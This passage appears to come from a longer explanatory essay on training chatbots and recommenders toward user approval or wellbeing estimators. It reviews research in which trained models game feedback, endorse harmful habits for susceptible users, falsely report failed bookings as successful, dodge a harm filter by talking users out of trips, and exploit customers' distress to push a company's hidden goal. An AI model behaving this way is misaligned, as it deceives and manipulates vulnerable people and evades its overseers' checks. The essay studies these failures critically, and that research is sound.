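Suppose three replies leave an angry customer annoyed (−1) and a fourth leaves him neutral (0). The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth reply earns 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7. Training rewards the system for calming him down even though he isn't happy. If every reply pleases him equally, the standard deviation is zero and training skips the example. But a reply that the simulator overrates will still score higher than the others.

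Researchers can check whether a booking succeeded separately from the user's mood. When they trained LUSTER on the emotion advantage alone, simulated users' average sentiment rose from 0.342 to 0.404 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.7 to 49.0 per cent, and missing and invented details became more common. Adding a reward for completing the task raised completion to 58.0 per cent, with sentiment at 0.352. Completion rose slightly when the researchers repeated the mood-only training with a different language model, so the loss isn't inevitable.

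### From a simulated mood to a real one

Feng and colleagues also tested LUSTER on paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the most direct test on real people among these studies. Across about 100 conversations with each system, the workers' mood ratings averaged 4.22 out of 5 with the full LUSTER and 4.05 with a version that had no emotion training. They said the full version had provided everything they needed 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the other version, a difference that chance could easily explain. The workers didn't try the version trained only on mood, so we don't know whether they would have enjoyed its bad service as much as the simulated users did. The workers also wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users.

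A large rise in simulated mood probably reflects some real improvement. Before training, 76 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's support conversations ended with a score below 10, and a chatbot that upsets simulated users that often would probably annoy many people too. Smaller differences between chatbots that already score well are much less informative, because changing the simulator can move the score by 20 points.

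Mei's score of 71 means only that a language model predicts she will feel better by the end of the conversation. The simulation ends there, so whether she then calls her sister has no effect on the reward.

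## Policies that raise the score by changing or selecting users

A chatbot that talks to Mei every week for a year can gradually change what pleases her. If it serves many people, it can also learn which of them are easy to please and behave differently with them. It couldn't do either in a single conversation.

A policy can raise its score by changing or selecting users only if the score depends on the person. The 2022 video estimator gives a clip the same score whoever watches it, so a recommender can't raise that score by changing the viewer. Hearts, thumbs-up ratings and the emotions of simulated users depend on the person's state, so a policy trained on them can score higher by influencing that state.

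### Two dinners

Nadia is spending two nights in an unfamiliar town, and an app chooses her restaurants. The app's reward is her satisfaction, which is 5 plus the quality of the dinner minus the quality she expected. She arrives expecting a quality of 6.

If the app sends her to a restaurant of quality 7, her satisfaction is 5 + 7 − 6 = 6. She then expects a 7, so an equally good dinner on the second night gives a satisfaction of 5, for a total of 11.

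The app could instead tell her that the town's food is terrible and send her to a café of quality 4, for a satisfaction of 3. Suppose the warning and the café together lower her expectation to 2. A dinner of quality 7 on the second night then gives a satisfaction of 10, for a total of 13.

The app scores higher even though Nadia has eaten worse meals. The score is accurate, since she really is delighted on the second night. With the warning, the total is 15 minus her expectation for the second night, so warning her raises the total if the app can push that expectation below 4. An app rewarded only for tonight's dinner would choose the good restaurant, which scores 6 rather than 3.

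Treating users differently can also raise the score. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's users rate flattery 9 and candour 5, while everyone else rates flattery 3 and candour 7. A chatbot that can't tell the two groups apart scores highest by being candid with everyone, averaging 6.96. It would switch to flattery only if more than half its users preferred flattery. A chatbot that can tell them apart flatters the 2 per cent and averages 7.04, a difference that a company watching the average would hardly notice.

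### A recommender that moves people's tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed forecasting, before deployment, how a recommender will change what people like, and penalizing those changes during training. They call these changes induced preference shifts.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's taste is represented as a direction, in degrees, and items that point the same way are more engaging to that user. The recommender shows a selection, the user picks an item, and the user's taste then drifts towards what they expect to see in future, because it is convenient to like what is on offer. All the users started near 130 degrees. To give the recommender a reason to shift their tastes, the researchers made users' choices more predictable around two other directions, where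 it could get more engagement.

A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the method estimates them from past choices. The researchers trained a network on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's current taste from their history, and a fixed formula uses that estimate to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to what users chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method has the recommender pick a selection, samples a choice from the network's prediction, adds that choice to the history and repeats. The estimates were almost as good as those of a method that used the exact rules for how the simulated tastes changed.

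The researchers then had to decide which shifts to allow. They treated two paths as safe, one where tastes stay as they were at the start and one where they develop as they would under a recommender that shows items at random. The penalized recommender maximizes

r(current taste) + r(initial taste) + r(taste under random recommendations),

where r is how engaging the chosen items are to someone with that taste. The table gives the totals for recommenders that look only one step ahead and for ones that plan for the long term.

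| Whose taste judges the items | One step ahead | Long term | Long term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Taste under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users' tastes in one region. Users with their original tastes would have found its selections worthless. With the penalty, tastes stayed much closer to the safe paths.

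The higher sum is weak evidence by itself, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30 per cent, which a company might not accept.

In practice, a company would have to train its recommender against the learned model of its users, and that model can be exploited too. When the researchers trained this way without the penalty for moving tastes away from the safe paths, the model estimated the recommender's sum at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. With the penalty, the estimate was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

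The random recommender is also a questionable stand-in for having no recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people closely follow even random recommendations. And the penalty applies to every departure from the safe paths, even one the user welcomes, such as a growing love of jazz.

Later work keeps the comparison with a baseline but changes the limits. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits both the total shift a system may cause and the size of any single step. With only one of these limits, a system could cause the whole permitted shift in one evening or let small nudges add up for years. When preferences are unobservable, the paper suggests comparing what people would choose in one fixed situation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population whose members influence each other.

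### Finding the users who are easy to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from recommenders to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from simulated users who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. After each round of training, the model held new conversations, which were used in the same way for the next round.

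There were four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit and wanted encouragement to continue. In the second, a booking system always failed, but users did not see the failure. In the third, users were undecided about trying something risky. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four set-ups. The therapy chatbot endorsed the habits, and the booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot talking to undecided users left out the risks, because users who went ahead gave higher ratings later in the conversation. This set-up comes closest to changing the person, though the researchers call it unrealistic. They describe their results as gaming users' feedback rather than tampering with it, since the chatbot mostly exploits what users already want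 and doesn't change their values in a lasting way.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then varied the share of therapy users who rewarded it. Even when only 2 per cent did, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement, at nearly the same rate as with larger shares. Carroll says in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that the chatbot behaved appropriately with the other 98 per cent, or much as it had before training.

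The chatbot could tell the users apart because each conversation started with a short profile. Susceptible users had traits such as following the advice of authorities without question, and the others were independent. The researchers worried that this made the task too easy, so they tried other cues, with half the users susceptible:

| Difference between the two groups | Result |
|---|---|
| No profile, but fairly revealing messages | Learned faster than with profiles |
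| No profile and only subtle differences in the messages | Struggled with one reply, succeeded with two |
| Identical opening messages | Harmful with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others |
| Favourite colour, red or blue | Learned faster than with profiles of gullibility |

The result for colours shows that the cue need not relate to vulnerability. The researchers suspect that a profile describing someone as gullible even slowed learning, because it made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

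When the openings were identical, the chatbot had to infer the user's type from the conversation, and its mistakes matter more when susceptible users are rare. If it still behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with other users, but only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, about 93 per cent of the harmful conversations would be with people who dislike such replies. Their low ratings would discourage the behaviour, so the researchers expect the rates to depend on the mix of users.

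The post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share. If 2 per cent of a chatbot's hundred million users were susceptible, that would be two million people.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Harm fell only slightly, even when this data made up 75 per cent of the mix. But the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity improved, which made it look safer than it was. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original model on these tests, which don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The researchers guess that the tests would detect much more of it if the cues were added.

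They also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none worked reliably.

In the therapy setting, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, and by the end it was removing almost every conversation. The chatbot still became harmful because users preferred the slightly worse replies among those that passed, and training on that preference led it to produce replies much worse than any in the training data.

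The filter failed differently in the booking setting. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then began talking users out of them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was given the booking failures and instructed to treat hiding an error as deception, but it did not block these replies. Users would soon discover a missing ticket, but they might never realize that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to increase its reward.

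The trained models could also write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, they almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, even when the user's profile made this absurd. The written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but these justifications show that a stated concern for wellbeing is poor evidence of safety.

### How far the result carries over to real users

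The chatbot that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained on validation-seeking characters likewise targeted them only when it could see each user's goal. Otherwise it had little information about the goal, which could be predicted from the opening message with a balanced accuracy of only 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A meaningless tag for each type of user, similar to the favourite colours, didn't produce targeting, but the researchers tried it in only one run, which also reached a different reward from the others.

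Real conversations probably fall between these extremes. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which people checked what models had inferred about their politics. The models were right about half the time. Earlier conversation made them agree more with a user's political views only if it revealed something about those views.

Some models adjust their pressure to a person's weaknesses without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant and a hidden goal, such as getting an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen pushed the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do it. In nine open models, customers who mentioned money trouble faced such pressure 10.4 percentage points more often than those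 who said money was no issue, after subtracting the difference found when the models had no hidden goal. The company gave these models their goal, whereas the models in Williams and colleagues' work acquired theirs through training on feedback.

The main doubt about the 2024 experiments is that they involved no real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same tasks and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real ones. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that models playing users are too predictable and cooperative. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites findings that tests with simulated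 users give poor estimates of an assistant's performance.

Williams and colleagues reply that they need only a small minority of real users to give feedback like this, and that repeatedly deploying such a chatbot on people would be expensive and possibly unethical. This is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't so easily pleased, but a weaker one to the objection that real people may be harder to tell apart than profiles written to sound gullible or independent. The rates of harm in the experiments are therefore a poor guide to real products, but the incentive to target gullible users doesn't depend on those rates.

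### Whose judgement counts

When a policy changes what someone wants, they may disagree with their earlier self about whether it did them good. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order some. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might score highest by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minds eating such food.

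They model this by giving the person a reward function that can change at each step, partly because of what the policy does. Adding up the rewards then requires choosing which version of the person scores each step. For Nadia, the choice changes the totals a great deal:

| Whose expectations count | Good restaurant twice | Warning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's on each night | 11 | 13 |
| Nadia's on arrival | 12 | 9 |
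| Nadia's on the second night | 10 | 17 |

Her case is still easy because the good restaurant scores 3 points higher, its advantage in quality, whenever both plans are judged against the same expectation. The warning scores higher only when the app can change her expectation and be scored against the new one.

In harder cases, a user's different selves disagree even about the same plan. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will come to believe them and want more. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the total becomes positive at the third exposure. Bob as he is today would never want this plan, but once converted he would always want it.

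Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | What the policy may do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Convert Bob, if he then enjoys the result | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The same, looking one step ahead | Whatever pleases now | Permits clickbait that erodes trust later |
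| The person at the end | Make any change that the changed person approves of | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Pursue the original wishes | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| The person they would have become without the system | Follow their natural development | Gives up on improving it |
| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Help without altering that development | May permit almost nothing |
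| One self chosen as correct | Pursue that self's wishes | Somebody has to choose |
| Every self they could become | Only what none of them ranks below inaction | May permit only inaction |

Recommenders trained for long-term engagement resemble the first row. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished replies resembles the third row, because people judge each reply after it has affected them.

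Letting the original person judge has two problems. Hibbard's later design took this approach by having today's Anna rate her future. The approach would keep Bob a believer if he already was one when the designer recorded his wishes. It also allows policies that change people. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A policy serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

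The last row is the most cautious answer, allowing only policies that no self ranks below inaction. Suppose Nadia would have found restaurants of quality 5 without the app. Every version of her prefers either of the app's plans to that, so both are allowed. The researchers therefore also exclude any policy that every self judges worse than another allowed policy, which rules out the warning. For Bob, though, only inaction is allowed, because every other option is worse than inaction in the judgement of at least one self.

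Changing how far ahead the policy plans doesn't solve the problem either. Planning one step ahead protects Bob and Nadia but favours clickbait, whose harms come later. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on one or two replies at a time. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, so their experiments can't show what a policy would learn with more time to influence a user.

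Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that any one answer is right in every case. They are somewhat reassured that people help each other acceptably without having settled the question.

### Therapy, teaching and manipulation

A ban on all influence over users would also prevent much of the good a chatbot could do. Someone who goes to a therapist usually wants to change, and a music teacher hopes students will come to enjoy pieces that bore them now. A therapy chatbot that served only its client's original preferences might encourage the thought patterns the client came to escape.

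The reward values alone don't distinguish these cases from manipulation. A therapist might lower a perfectionist's expectations of her own work, and she is then happier with the same results. The arithmetic is the same as in Nadia's case, but most people would call the therapist's influence treatment and the influence on Nadia a trick. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out more generally that changing the story attached to the same mathematics can make an influence seem welcome instead of sinister.

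The difference seems to lie in how the change happens. The perfectionist asked for help, knows what the therapist is trying to do and can argue back, and her standards were in fact too high. Nadia didn't ask for lower expectations, and what the app told her was false. Approval afterwards doesn't show that a change was acceptable, since Bob also approves once he has been converted. Approval beforehand is better evidence, but people can't always foresee what they will come to value. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest letting people's preferences cover the changes themselves, so that someone could want to become calmer but not less ambitious.

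*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shift over time and concludes that a designer has to understand why a judgement changed. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, the system should follow them. If the change is illegitimate, the system might do better to ignore it. A limit on the size or speed of change would restrict successful therapy as much as an equally large manipulation.

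Checking how a change happened requires reading the conversation as well as the ratings. Jiang and colleagues tried a narrow version of this, counting a push as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the company's option, decide immediately or stop asking others, but not if it only expressed sympathy or explained costs. Detectors trained to identify exploitative pushes from the reply alone were 79 per cent accurate, while general language models averaged at most 62 per cent. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

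## Trials that compare what people like with how they fare

The manipulation experiments used language models as simulated users, so they couldn't measure how people fared weeks later. Other researchers have run randomized trials on several thousand people. These trials help show whether a chatbot trained on a perfect predictor of momentary approval would benefit its users, a question that a better estimator can't settle.

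A trial can test this by giving people chatbots that differ in likeability and measuring something other than liking. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared advice on personal problems with small talk. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) both varied flattery. The table describes each paper's main trial.

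| Trial | People | What differed | Contact with the chatbot | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 (UK) | Personal advice or chat about hobbies | One 20-minute conversation | 2–3 weeks later |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 (UK) | Five degrees of friendliness | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | End of the month |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 (US) | Endorsement or disapproval | One conversation of eight turns | Straight afterwards |
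| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 (US) | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 12 conversations in three weeks | End of the three weeks |

### Advice that people took

In the advice trial, people chose to talk to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group, where advice came up only in passing. People were nearly as willing to act when the problem was serious or the advice was hard to reverse. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that a chatbot had justified badly.

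Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. Among people who had followed the advice they were given, those advised on a personal problem were no more likely to say it had made them feel better than those advised on a hobby.

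If a designer had used people's mood at the end of the conversation as the reward, it would have favoured conversations about hobbies. A chatbot trained on it might learn to change the subject to gardening when someone wanted to talk about their divorce. Going by the follow-up, this would have neither harmed nor helped the average person.

Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one. The conversation was short, most of the problems were fairly minor, and a filter removed the rare harmful reply before anyone saw it. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised wellbeing at the follow-up slightly, by 0.05, but not above the level in the hobby group.

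### Friendliness that wears off

Kirk and colleagues controlled a Llama model's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They multiplied the vector by λ, which ranged from −1 to 1. At 1, the chatbot joked, talked about its feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while at −1 it was formal and distant.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points per session. At that rate it would have closed after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended first. Ratings of single conversations therefore overstate how much the same people would favor the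 friendly versions a month later. People never found the friendly versions more helpful.

Attachment grew over the same month. Each week, people reported more sadness about conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions and in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less understood over time. Based on individual trends, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This happened to about one more person for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one.

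The friendly versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, and this benefit also shrank. They had no detectable effect on later emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. The result for loneliness and social contact was similar.

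The topic mattered slightly more. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. The personal conversations were more likeable at first, but the people who had them ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than the politics group's.

The five versions also work as a very small optimization experiment. People found λ = 0.5 the most engaging, so a company that kept the best-rated version would have chosen it. That version also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. At λ = 1 the chatbot put people off. Optimizing for approval would therefore have stopped short of maximum friendliness, but at about the worst setting for anyone worried about dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28.

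### Flattery and the people around the user

A chatbot can also please people by telling them they are right. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people discussed a real past quarrel with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who were endorsed rated the replies 0.46 points higher in quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

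Nobody knows who was at fault in those quarrels, so some of these people may have been right to think they weren't. Two more experiments, with 1,605 people, avoided this problem by using written scenarios in which a Reddit forum had judged the main character to be in the wrong. The effects were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the scenario, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsing one. Telling participants that a person, rather than an AI, had written the reply didn't change its influence.

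The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the experiments compared praise with blame. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people apologetic. The experiments also measured only people's intentions, within minutes, and did not track whether they made up with their friends.

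Ibrahim and colleagues fixed both problems. Their neutral chatbot used a second step to remove leftover praise from its replies, and they followed people for three weeks. Participants found the flattering chatbot more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But by the end they were less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

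This is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who had the neutral chatbot will be more satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The researchers had also labelled this measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs repeating. People in the flattery group spent as much time with others as before. With the neutral chatbot, people felt clearly better understood by friends and family than by the AI (a gap of 0.56 points), but with the flattering one the gap was only 0.13. The type of chatbot made no difference to people's general mood.

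The appeal of flattery also seems to last longer than that of friendliness. Over the three weeks, people felt more and more understood by the flattering chatbot, whereas in the friendliness trial that feeling declined. The two teams varied different things and asked about different topics, so the results may not really conflict. But they suggest that a company that waited a month before collecting ratings would correct its opinion of friendliness much more than its opinion of flattery.

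### Chatbots that helped

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average, anxiety by 31 per cent and eating concerns by 19 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures don't subtract any improvement in the waiting-list group, and people on waiting lists often improve somewhat too.

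Therabot's users got better and also liked the chatbot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that they trusted it and could communicate with it about as well as with a professional.

Older, simpler therapy chatbots have smaller effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies with 1,301 people and finds a reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations, though the results varied a lot between studies. For anxiety, eight studies show essentially no effect. In one of the first trials, described in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks ended up about 0.44 standard deviations less depressed than students who only got information.

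These benefits are about twice as large as the harm in the flattery trial, so it would be odd to take only the harm seriously. But the people in the therapy trials had symptoms that could improve, and the designers had built in methods that psychologists already knew to work. The researchers also didn't compare a more likeable version with a less likeable one, so the results don't show that being liked contributed to the benefits.

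A supportive manner alone did much less in a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). Nearly 300 new students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, which is a harder comparison to beat than a waiting list.

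People may do slightly better without a tool they choose to use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used AI mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, partly because they asked others for help they would otherwise have got from AI. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break to do them good.

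### Whether perfect approval would be a safe target

A system that chose chatbots by predicting approval perfectly would have picked the flattering one and the moderately friendly one, leaving people slightly less happy with their friends or more attached to a chatbot. Momentary approval is therefore a poor target even when it is predicted perfectly, although the average harm in these trials is small.

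The averages cover a few weeks in the lives of mostly healthy adults. They could hide serious harm to a few people, but Luettgau and colleagues looked for this and found that about 6 to 8 per cent of people got noticeably worse whichever conversation they had. That is reassuring about one conversation but is weak evidence about the effects of a year of them. Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported, and someone who has been told for three weeks that they are right might describe their friendships differently even if the friendships haven't changed.

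The researchers also did not train these chatbots on a wellbeing estimator. They used instructions and a steering vector to produce behaviour much like that of existing products, so the trials provide evidence about approval as a target but only indirect evidence about optimizing for it. A policy trained hard on approval could go further than any of these chatbots did, as the GPT-4o update did with flattery.

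### Rewarding what happens later

Anderson and colleagues want companies to change the target by adding an optional chatbot mode aimed at users' wellbeing. The ordinary chatbot would remain for coding, summaries and other work that a user can judge at once. In the new mode, users would choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. Companies would follow up with volunteers days or weeks later, using existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would use the answers first to test the mode and later, if the measures proved sound, to train it.

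Anderson and colleagues' main example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them back. The comforting reply is that the other person is probably just busy. This reply is fine once, but repeating it for several weeks may keep the user from accepting that the other person isn't interested. Ratings of single replies would never penalize this pattern. The researchers describe three kinds of training signal that could, at increasing cost.

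The easiest option is to score a single reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or consider the other person's view. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. Even then, the score would be another proxy. A chatbot trained on it could end every message by asking how the other person might see things, even when the user had already spent a week dwelling on that question.

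A value model provides a signal that takes more resources to produce. It predicts how a conversation will turn out from the part that has happened so far. Suppose Priya is deciding whether to leave her job, and the outcome is how satisfied she is with her decision a month later, from 0 to 100. The model predicts 50 at the start, then 60, 58 and 70 after the chatbot's three replies. Each reply's score is the change in the prediction, so the scores are +10, −2 and +12. A month later Priya answers 55, so a final correction of 55 − 70 = −15 brings the total to 5, the difference between her answer and the original prediction.

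This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, which Anderson and colleagues mention. Like the rewards for changes in Mei's mood, it doesn't change which conversation is best. The value model's errors along the way cancel out if Priya answers. If she doesn't, and the company uses the last prediction in place of her answer, the total stays at 20. Training then reinforces whatever raised the prediction, and the value model becomes an ordinary reward model that a policy can exploit.

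The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by their later results, favouring those that people regret less or that left them clearer about their situation. Nobody has to judge which reply helped, but the labels would be very noisy. If two chatbots differ as much as the flattering and neutral ones did in their effect on social satisfaction, comparing one user of each would favour the worse chatbot about 44 per cent of the time. With a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the error rate would be nearly 49 per cent.

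### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that such outcomes are too noisy to measure and that collecting them would invade people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is hard and ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already train on engagement and similar measures, and that this training may affect people's lives just as much, without anyone checking how.

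The noise is a smaller problem for testing than for training. A company comparing two versions would need answers from about 6,300 users of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could get that many answers from volunteers. Learning which of a thousand replies caused the difference would take far more data. The privacy objection is also stronger for training, because a value model needs people's conversations linked to how their lives went afterwards.

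Others object that the mode would be paternalistic, since somebody has to decide what counts as a good life. Its defenders reply that users would choose the mode, see a short explanation whenever its choice differed from theirs, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want companies to audit those too.

Making the mode optional answers much of this objection, but the people who would gain most may not choose it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Still, nearly half chose the neutral or the challenging one after only three exchanges with each, so there seems to be real demand for something other than flattery. Labels explaining what each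 chatbot was for might increase that demand.

Anderson and colleagues reject the suggestion that better product design would be enough without new training. They argue that a coaching menu added to a model trained for approval would keep working against that training.

A harder question for the proposal is whether a coach would help at all. The trials it cites show that pleasing people does them little good, but not that challenging them does more. In the three-week trial, the challenging chatbot was no better for people's mood than the flattering one. The challenging chatbot had only been told to point out flaws in people's reasoning, so this is a weak test of a coach mode trained on outcomes, and no trial has tested such a mode yet.

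### How a predictor of later outcomes could fail

Asking people later removes some errors, such as the high early ratings for friendliness. But a model trained to predict those later answers is still a wellbeing estimator, and a policy could exploit it in the same ways as other estimators.

In the advice trial, people who followed GPT-4o's advice had better wellbeing at the follow-up than people who didn't, by 0.11 on the combined score. In the hobby group the difference was 0.17. Tips about hobbies seem unlikely to do more good than advice about health or work, so following advice is probably partly a sign that someone was ready to make changes anyway. A model trained on these records would learn that a user who says "I'll do it tonight" tends to fare well. A chatbot trained to score well on that model could then learn to get promises from every user, which would be a causal failure. It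 might also learn to flatter users, since people followed advice more often when GPT-4o had flattered them in the conversation.

Randomly varying the chatbot's replies would help separate their effects from differences that already existed between users. An optional coaching mode makes this harder, because people who choose it probably differ from people who don't.

Regret is also a risky outcome because people regret a quarrel less when they are convinced they were right, and the endorsing chatbot convinced them of that. If Cheng and colleagues had asked about regret a month later, the flattered group might well have reported less of it, in which case a reward for low regret would favour flattery. The survey would also leave out the friend who never got an apology. Anderson and colleagues suggest separate limits on harm to other people, but a company would need a way to detect that harm.

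A policy can also change who answers the survey. Suppose 80 of 100 users would rate their lives 6 out of 10 and the other 20 would rate theirs 2, for an average of 5.2. If the unhappy users stop using the chatbot and ignore the survey, the average rises to 6 although nobody is better off. About 95 per cent of people in the advice trial answered, but a company relying on volunteers would get far fewer responses. The reward would also not depend on anything that happened to people after the survey, whatever date the company chose for it.

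## How much optimization an estimator withstands and what protects it

A policy can exploit even a good predictor of people's later answers, so designers need to know how hard they can optimize against an estimator before people stop benefiting. Testing this on people would be very expensive, since each level of optimization would need its own group of users. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that use a language model in place of people.

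### A large model in place of the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) uses a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model, then optimized new replies for the proxies' scores. Because the gold model can easily score any reply, they could track both scores throughout. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

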